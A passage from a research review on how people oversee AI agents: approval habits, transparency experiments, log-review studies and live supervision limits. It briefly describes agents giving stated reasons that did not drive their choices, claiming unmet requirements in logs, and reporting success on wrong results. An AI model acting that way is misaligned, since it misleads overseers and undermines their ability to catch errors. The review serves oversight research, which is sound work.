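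Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were as specific as before. Someone who had stopped thinking about the code would be more likely to leave short, generic remarks, so the result is some evidence against habituation. It is not decisive, because a reviewer who skims most changes and reads a few carefully would leave the same record. A finer analysis found that individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but in different directions for different people, with no sign of a general decline.

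Other studies suggest that part of the decline in commenting has little to do with agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Some pull requests in the second group probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, but a drop this large in both groups suggests that reviewers are short of time for everyone's code.

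Reviewers do scrutinize agents' code. At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. These comparisons don't track individual reviewers over time, so each reviewer's scrutiny could still start high and gradually decline.

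People who review agents' code repeatedly are also unusual. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. At the company, the share of all pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68% as automated review spread. Organisations may lose more scrutiny by skipping human review than through gradual changes in how the remaining reviewers work.

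Approvals clearly rose among these 400 reviewers, but the cause hasn't been established. Inserting known defects of equal difficulty into early and late pull requests would settle the question. If reviewers caught fewer of the later defects, justified trust couldn't explain the drop. Anthropic's experiment came closer to this test by planting a known danger, so the decline it found within sessions is better evidence of fading attention than the months of approvals on GitHub.

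### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Data on live work from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) complicate the idea that people just stop paying attention as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

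Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, users who turn off the prompts may still be supervising the agent, and experienced users might make better use of live narration than novices.

The figures are compatible with this, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors. A new user who dislikes an action can reject it at the prompt. Once the prompts are off, the user has to interrupt instead, so the interruption rate can rise even if users object no more often. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from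 the start.

Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. One can't tell whether that rate is high or low without knowing how many turns contained an error.

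Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop was probably justified, at least in part, because the agent needed less correcting.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed real coding sessions independently of Anthropic, found that Claude Code's users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. They pushed back far more often once a turn had ended, after roughly 46% of their prompts. Users can still undo many edits at that point, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

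## Whether explanations improve judgement or only confidence

In the permission-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people judged an agent's requests somewhat better when they also saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. Well before language-model agents existed, human-factors researchers ran similar experiments. They gave people an automated system whose mistakes the researchers already knew, and varied how much information came with its actions or advice. These experiments are the closest older test of narration, because any difference between groups must come from the messages. But in most of them, the system recommended something and waited for an answer, so the results apply more directly to plans and permission prompts than to live step messages.

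### What, why and what next

Much of this research uses a model developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It sorts the information an agent can give into three levels, which follow Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving, comprehending and projecting. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

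An agent buying museum tickets might write "Selecting two tickets for Sunday" (level 1), "Saturday is sold out" (level 2) and "The next page takes payment, and I don't know whether the tickets are refundable" (level 3).

Chen and colleagues do not think an overseer always needs all three levels, since someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also say that trust should not be expected to rise with transparency, because a person who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. By this standard, a good display leads people to accept more of an agent's correct proposals and fewer of its wrong ones.

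### Choosing plans and routes

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) found that participants performed better and trusted an agent more when it gave them more information, with no increase in workload or response time. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with the basic plan, eight with reasons added, and eight with reasons and predictions.

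*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews this experiment, reports that participants with the fullest display were also the best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. This suggests that the rise in trust did not simply reflect people agreeing with the agent more often. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, described in the same review, the display showed uncertainty separately from other predictions. Participants again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond.

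*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that additional information could also do harm. In the first experiment, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones because command told them by message whether a hazard marked on the map was real or had cleared.

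One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour. A second experiment repeated all three conditions but marked possible hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. The d′ values in the last column below are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

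| Hazards shown on | Message | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Suggestion only | 54% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Current route | With reason | 19% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Current route | With reason and age | 44% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 17% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Both routes | With reason | 15% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Both routes | With reason and age | 25% | 26% | 1.3 |

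In the first experiment, participants given a few words of explanation accepted wrong suggestions almost two thirds less often and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Also showing how old the information was undid most of this gain.

Participants' opinions of the agent were a poor guide to how well they supervised it. Those who saw only the reason made the best decisions, but they rated the agent lowest for usability and trusted it significantly less than those who saw the age as well. Better awareness of a situation also doesn't guarantee better judgement of an agent's advice. The group that saw the age scored much higher than the reason-only group on questions about objects and people around the convoy, yet it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

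In the second experiment, reasons had no significant effect. Comparing the two experiments also shows why studies have to count false alarms. Without reasons, people who could see hazards on both routes accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% for people who could see only one route. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce complacency. But the people who could see hazards on both routes also rejected 31% of the correct suggestions, compared with 7% for the other group, and d′ barely differed, so they were mostly just more suspicious. Comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within one.

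The average in the second experiment may also hide differences between people. According to the 2018 review, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation did better than high scorers when the agent gave reasons, but not when it gave none. The reasons seemed to harm the high scorers' performance more than they improved anyone's. Each condition had 20 people, so the subgroups were small and the result needs replication.

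Wright and colleagues paused the simulation while participants made each decision, so they tested whether people can judge a suggestion when they have time to think and the agent does not move on while they read. A third of the suggestions were wrong, which gave participants far more reason to check than most users of a competent agent have.

### Spoken messages in a moving car

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested something closer to live narration. They had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian. Depending on their group, the students heard a voice say "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or a combination of the two, or heard nothing. The car braked without the driver's approval, and the driver still had to steer.

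Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. When the voice did not announce the braking, mentioning the obstacle made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car did not control.

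If this is right, a steady series of messages such as "Running the tests now" could make an overseer more passive than silence would. But the evidence is thin. The researchers examined six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only this one showed a significant effect. An interaction this strong would occur by chance about once in 90 tests, so the chance of finding at least one among six independent measures is roughly 6%. The experiment also measured how well people drove, not whether they noticed the car making a mistake.

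Drivers who were told both what and why drove most safely but also reported the most negative feelings, perhaps because they had too much to take in at once. As in the convoy experiment, asking people which message they liked would not have identified the one that helped.

The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* reports that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted. An explanation must come before the action to give people a chance to prevent a mistake, but this finding doesn't show that early explanations help them notice one.

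### Control rooms and the wider pattern

Nuclear power plants provide a different test, because their automation ranges from controllers for single pieces of equipment to systems that work more like an independent colleague. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency can be a powerful remedy when operators do not see how automation is affecting individual components. They warned developers not to assume that the same holds for agent-like automation. One plausible reason is that a display of what a controller is doing to a valve gives operators a measurement they would otherwise lack, whereas an agent's account of a long task requires much more interpretation.

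*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a later report for the US Department of Energy, examined the evidence for Chen and colleagues' three-level model and judged it premature to treat the model as validated. Task performance improved as predicted in only some experiments, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Different teams had also put different information at the same level, a problem that Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* noted independently. "Level 2" in one experiment may therefore have little in common with "level 2" in another, which makes it hard to say how much narration an agent should provide.

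A system that tells its supervisors nothing can be unsafe too. Skraaning and colleagues also discuss the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots.

Reviews that pool many experiments are more favourable, and generally associate transparency with more accurate use of automation without increasing decision time or reported workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on automated systems for avoiding collisions, likewise found effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

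Surprisingly, the extra information did not increase reported workload. Chen and colleagues had expected an increase, since more information should take more effort to process. Well-designed displays may save as much effort as they add. But people who skip the extra information will also report no extra workload, and a questionnaire can't distinguish them from people who read it easily.

### How an account can win agreement without improving judgement

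Higher scores don't always mean better judgement either. Imagine an agent that is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its correct proposals and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 88% and 63%. In both cases d′ is about 0.84, so the explanations have not helped people tell good proposals from bad. Yet the share of correct decisions rises:

without explanations: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74%

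with explanations: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 77.8%.

Most proposals are correct, so anything that makes people more likely to agree improves overall performance, even though they also accept more errors. If an experiment reports only overall performance, readers could conclude that explanations improved people's judgement when they only made people agree more often.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports an experiment in which people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions between ships. Telling them beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more often, and their performance improved. The explanation may have taught them when the aid was reliable, or it may just have persuaded them to use a tool that was usually right. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation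 brought no benefit.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

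People sometimes agree to a request because it comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. For 20 pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. People apparently paid more attention to the content of the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

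Many step messages resemble the empty reason. "I'm updating the configuration so that it is correct" sounds like an explanation but leaves out what was wrong and why the new value is right. The photocopier results suggest that such a message will increase approval most for steps that seem minor. This is a problem in programming, where a one-word change can disable a security check.

Showing effort can also make a result seem more valuable. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) used simulated websites, including one for booking travel. Some returned results at once, while others made people wait but showed the work in progress, such as which airlines the site was searching. People sometimes preferred the slower site that showed its work, even though the results were identical.

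An agent that lists forty completed steps gives its user a display similar to those Buell and Norton studied. The user may value the outcome more before looking at it, and therefore see less need to check it. The effect on checking is a guess, because Buell and Norton measured how people valued a service, not whether they caught errors. But their finding suggests that customers' enthusiasm for live updates isn't evidence that the updates support supervision.

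### When explanations make checking cheaper

Explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI, an error called overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer partly by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the task was hard, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and relied on wrong answers more. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

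A simple inequality captures the idea. If a check would reveal any error, it is worth making when

p × L > c,

where p is how likely the overseer thinks an error is, L is the cost of missing one and c is the cost of checking. Say that a missed error costs an hour of repairs and the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance of one. The check is then worth up to three minutes. If it takes five, a sensible person will skip it. If an explanation points to the one line that matters and reduces the check to a minute, the same person should make it.

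But the explanation may also change p, the overseer's estimate of the chance of an error, and so lead to less checking even though each check is quicker. If its orderly tone lowers that estimate to 1%, the check is worth only 36 seconds, and even the one-minute version no longer seems worthwhile.

This account treats overreliance as partly a choice. The study supports that view by showing that people would give up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The account also allows for errors that people don't choose, such as failing to notice a message. Mazes suit the theory unusually well, because following a proposed path to the exit is much easier than finding one. Checking an argument about a legal question or a program's design may take nearly as much work as producing it.

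### Whether the account fits the experiments

The account based on checking effort predicts that narration will improve judgement when a message gives the overseer a specific claim to compare with something they already know or can easily see, and when comparing them takes less effort than checking without the message. A message that only makes the agent seem competent should make the overseer more likely to accept both good and bad actions.

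Mercado and colleagues' result fits this account. Their agent was wrong because it had not properly accounted for outside information, which participants could compare with its reasons. RoboLeader's short reasons fit even better. A participant who read that there was fog ahead knew which of command's many messages to recall, and could reject the suggestion if the fog had cleared. The account could also explain why reasons stopped helping once the map showed hazards on both routes. The map already showed the information behind each suggestion, so a reason added less.

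The harm done by adding the age of the information is harder to explain. Participants could still check the reason, so on a strict reading they should have done at least as well as before. Wright and colleagues had predicted a decline from information overload, but people who saw the age did not report a higher workload, and they reported less frustration and time pressure than those who saw only the reason. A better explanation is that the age was ambiguous, because participants had no rule for deciding whether an hour-old report of fog was still reliable. This agrees with the maze studies, where explanations that were hard to understand led to more overreliance, but it is an interpretation made after the fact. Testing it would require a group that knew how quickly reports of each hazard go out of date.

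In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, an argument for the AI's answer gave people little they could compare with outside facts, so they had to do most of the original task themselves to judge it. A confidence score, as in the ship experiment, has the same weakness. People can use it to decide when to look more closely, but not what to look at.

The driving experiment fits this account only in part. "Obstacle ahead" directs attention to something the driver can see, whereas "Car is braking" reports what the driver can already feel. That would explain why adding the reason to the braking message helped drivers, but not why the reason alone was no better than silence. Since the drivers had no advice to accept or reject, the experiment is a weak test of the account either way.

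Recent work on language models mostly agrees with the older results. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises research in which explanations made AI systems seem more reliable even when the explanations were wrong, and in which length and visual cues increased trust further. A clearer display can also raise users' confidence in browsing agents' runs that contain errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, however, fuller permission prompts helped people judge an agent's actions, because the prompts included the user's original instructions, which people could compare with the action without relying on the agent's own account. People also took longer to decide, so extra information can sometimes improve judgement while slowing each decision, at least in a short experiment where deciding is their only task.

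Language models also require a larger revision of the older findings, because researchers in those experiments wrote the system's reasons themselves and made them match the situation. A language model's stated reason may have had no influence on its choice, as Young's experiments with planted hints showed. Such a reason can still be useful if it makes a claim about the world that the user can check. If an agent writes that it chose Sunday because Saturday is sold out, the user can look at the calendar and catch the mistake if Saturday tickets are available. But if Saturday is sold out and the agent actually chose Sunday because text on a reseller's page steered it there, the user will confirm the stated reason and probably approve the purchase without learning about the reseller's influence.

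## Checking an action log after the work is finished

Most experiments on agents' logs ask people to decide whether the result is right after the agent has stopped. They are still relevant to live narration because the log contains the same step messages, and a reviewer has time to read them slowly or twice. If people miss an error under these conditions, they would probably also miss it live. But a reviewer can no longer stop the agent and gets the whole log at once, while someone watching live gets it a line at a time.

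Many users read agents' messages only after the work is finished, if at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and when they looked at its log or reasoning, they mostly skimmed. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and checked the code afterwards. One developer read every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

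### Three studies of one browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the browser live, step in, or read the log later. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

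Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants learned of this assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

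In some failures, participants noticed the problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it. Another noticed that a list of tuna recipes was one short and thought it was probably good enough. The study shows that people with a full log can miss a lot, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the log helped them.

In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and could answer that the result was correct, wrong, or impossible to judge with the information they had. The researchers condensed the log in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited text explained the answer in a short paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full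 log remained available beside all three.

| Summary of the log | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 detections out of 23. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "too little information" as correct. With a standard correction for the perfect score, d′ is about 0.9 for the flowchart, 0.9 for the cited text and 2.1 for the specification. By this measure, readers of the cited text caught more errors than readers of the flowchart only because they were more suspicious. The d′ values are rough because participants accepted all but three of the correct answers in the whole study.

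The specification's lead may also have come from its tasks, because each design was tested on a different set. One wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 metres of a park in Manhattan offered early classes, which a reader might doubt without any log. One shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files. Readers of the specification also spent about two minutes longer on each task and consulted the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart, so extra reading could explain part of the difference.

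The third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with the original display and four with a new interface. The new interface added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to highlighted evidence. The researchers balanced the tasks between the displays, and half the answers were wrong. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

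| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when detecting an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are very wide. The one for accuracy is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit, the one for time is consistent with no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes no effect.

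Judging by the published averages, accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected fewer correct answers, with no net increase in errors caught. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new interface.

The change in confidence was more worrying. With the original display, participants who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.05 when it was correct and 3.64 when it was wrong, so they could have used their doubts to decide when to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished correct accepted answers from wrong ones. This result is based on 11 wrong acceptances per display and needs replication.

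Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they would not put in as much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may well catch fewer errors than these participants.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this explanation at least once. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

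An agent can choose a sensible website, run a sensible search and then misread one number. A flowchart shows the website and the order of the steps but not the misreading. This would explain why participants detected the fewest errors with the flowchart, although the tasks were unbalanced, which leaves some doubt.

Some invented figures show how little a reasonable process should count for. Suppose that 70% of an agent's runs are correct, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 80% of the wrong ones. For a run with a reasonable process, the chance of a correct result is

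(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 73%.

An overseer who reads the whole log and finds the process reasonable should be only three percentage points more confident that the result is correct. Finding an unreasonable process is much more informative, because it lowers the chance of a correct result from 70% to 37%. Participants found some errors this way. One noticed that an agent looking for hikes recommended by parents never checked whether the reviewers had children.

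Supporting evidence can mislead people, just as a sensible process can. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

The new interface in the third study also put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent claimed in its log to have met. The researchers added these marks by hand and deliberately followed the log even where it was wrong. They suspect the marks contributed to the rise in confidence. Participants in this study cited a reasonable process less often than those in the second, but they still missed almost half of the wrong answers.

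Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drew a similar inference from plans. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, and judged the code by how good the plan seemed. This saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan or follows a good plan badly.

### Detail and length

A log has to record every step in enough detail to include the misread number, which makes it long. Nine of the 12 participants in Magentic-UI's first study complained that its text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

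Participants in the second study ranked the full log last, on average, when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the full log first, because of its detail.

Better-organised logs can relieve some of this tension. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into a diagram of its actions that the user can open for details. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real sessions, half shown as diagrams and half as the coding tool's ordinary text log. With the diagrams, they answered 95% of questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text.

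*DiLLS* (2026) reports a similar gain from arranging a log in layers. The top layer shows the plan and the outcome of each part, the middle lists the steps within each part, and the bottom holds the raw records. Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with the layers and another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 without. The layers were especially useful for spotting poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a chronological log because the plan and the steps may be many screens apart.

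In both experiments, however, people knew there was something to find. The multiple-choice questions told participants what to look for, and the developers in the *DiLLS* study knew that the run had failed. An overseer whose agent has just reported success knows neither of these things. The results therefore suggest that a well-organised log helps people search faster once they have decided to search, which agrees with the faster detection in Magentic-UI's third study, but they don't show that it prompts anyone to start searching.

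The developers' confidence in their diagnoses was also higher with the layered display (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42). Three developers examined each run with each display, and all three named the same failure more often with the layered one (58% of failures, compared with 20%). This agreement suggests that the diagnoses were correct, but the layered display also marked plans and steps as failed, which would lead developers to the same places even if the marks were wrong.

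A well-organised log can still contain false entries. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who valued information about intermediate steps but distrusted summaries written by the agent, because these often described actions without evidence users could check. VibeTrace therefore builds its diagrams from recorded actions.

### Silent defects in finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, reported an experiment on silent errors. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. They saw the finished code, the agent's replies and the results of automatic checks, but no log of the agent's steps. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In the other two it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks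 covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They handed over defective code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about the defective code as about the code they had repaired.

Most of them had done some checking. One task was to add up gym members' charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards such a test, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

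| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. These participants would look diligent in a record of their clicks, but they had not asked what in particular could be wrong. Encouraging them to check more would have done little unless it also helped them choose what to check.

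Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. Detection varied even more by defect than by skill, from 1 in 12 for a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for the refund defect. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

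Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

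The researchers also tested whether sensors could reveal when oversight was failing. Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Some eye movements differed between successes and failures overall, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, these ratings were 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught.

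A visible failure may sharpen people's attention for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance. Across all silent defects, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also describes a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on, but that is too few people for a firm conclusion.

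Telling people what they had missed may have had a longer effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to check beyond the automatic tests, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because no comparison group continued without the feedback.

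The experiment shows that people can be confident and wrong about code that looks finished and passes its checks, even without a long log to read. It can't show whether the agent's replies helped or reassured people, because every participant saw them.

### Which errors a log exposed

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from showing an agent's process than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did. Twenty regular users of agents watched a replay of a run, with a progress checklist and a line describing the current activity, and then judged whether the agent had completed the task. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions when they had the chat, the completed checklist and the output, and in 15 of 23 when they could also open a graph of the steps.

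Every run contained an error, so the study can't show how much of the gain was suspicion. But the benefit varied with the kind of error, which general suspicion would not easily explain:

| Error in the run | Correct judgements without the graph | Correct judgements with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The run sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The run never wrote non-fiction books to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
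| The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph was most useful when an error changed the graph's shape. Someone who knew that the task required three sheets could see that only two branches led to a sheet. The unused reviews also appeared as a missing connection between two steps, but most participants overlooked it. The fictional location did not show in the graph, because the agent had carried out the right step but got the content wrong.

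This difference could explain why a graph of the process did well here and badly in the Microsoft study. Many of Magentic-UI's wrong answers depended on the content of a page or on a source the agent had not consulted, and a diagram of its main actions would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The graphs also differed in how much information they added. Wu and colleagues built theirs from the record of the agent's tool calls, let participants open each step's inputs and outputs, and compared it with a display that had no detailed log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave everyone the full log, so their flowchart mostly condensed information participants already had.

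Participants did best when they compared sources, such as the original request and the output. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, compared with 1 of the 10 where they looked only at the output and neither of the 2 where they looked only at the graph. Careful people are probably more likely to compare sources, so these figures may overstate the benefit of comparing. Still, they are consistent with the code results, where the successful checks compared the program's behaviour with a specific requirement.

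Magentic-UI's users found lists of assumptions helpful for a similar reason. An ordinary log records that the agent looked up a price, and the reader has to work out that it could have looked up a different one. A line stating that the agent assumed no guests would come makes the alternative explicit. Participants also valued being told what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which the flowchart and cited text could not show. But the researchers wrote these lists by hand. A system that generated them automatically would have to identify which choices were assumptions, and two participants already suspected that a short list meant something was missing.

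Some errors did not appear in the log. When the agent compiled tuna recipes, it usually failed because it did not scroll down to a section whose heading was on the screen, and a log has no entry for a page the agent never reads. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search was complete. To find such an omission, a reader has to know what else the agent could have looked at, which often means redoing part of the task.

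In other cases, a log could not show whether there was an error. The aquarium's ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. A complete and truthful log could have shown them which price the agent used, but the original request contained no instruction about which one to use.

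## Watching an agent live and stepping in

Someone watching an agent live has to keep up with it, unlike someone reading a finished log. To stop an error, they must read each message while the screen is changing, realise that this step needs their judgement although dozens before it did not, and halt the agent before the step takes effect.

### When reading falls behind

To illustrate the limits of live supervision with invented numbers, suppose that an agent takes a step every 12 seconds and posts a message with each one. The overseer needs 4 seconds to read the message, 3 to compare it with the page and, if something is wrong, another 2 to decide and press the stop button.

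One agent takes up 7 of every 12 seconds, which a dedicated overseer can manage. Two agents post a message every 6 seconds between them, so an overseer who spends 7 seconds on each falls further behind with every message. In general, there are too many agents to follow when

number of agents × (reading time + checking time) > time per step.

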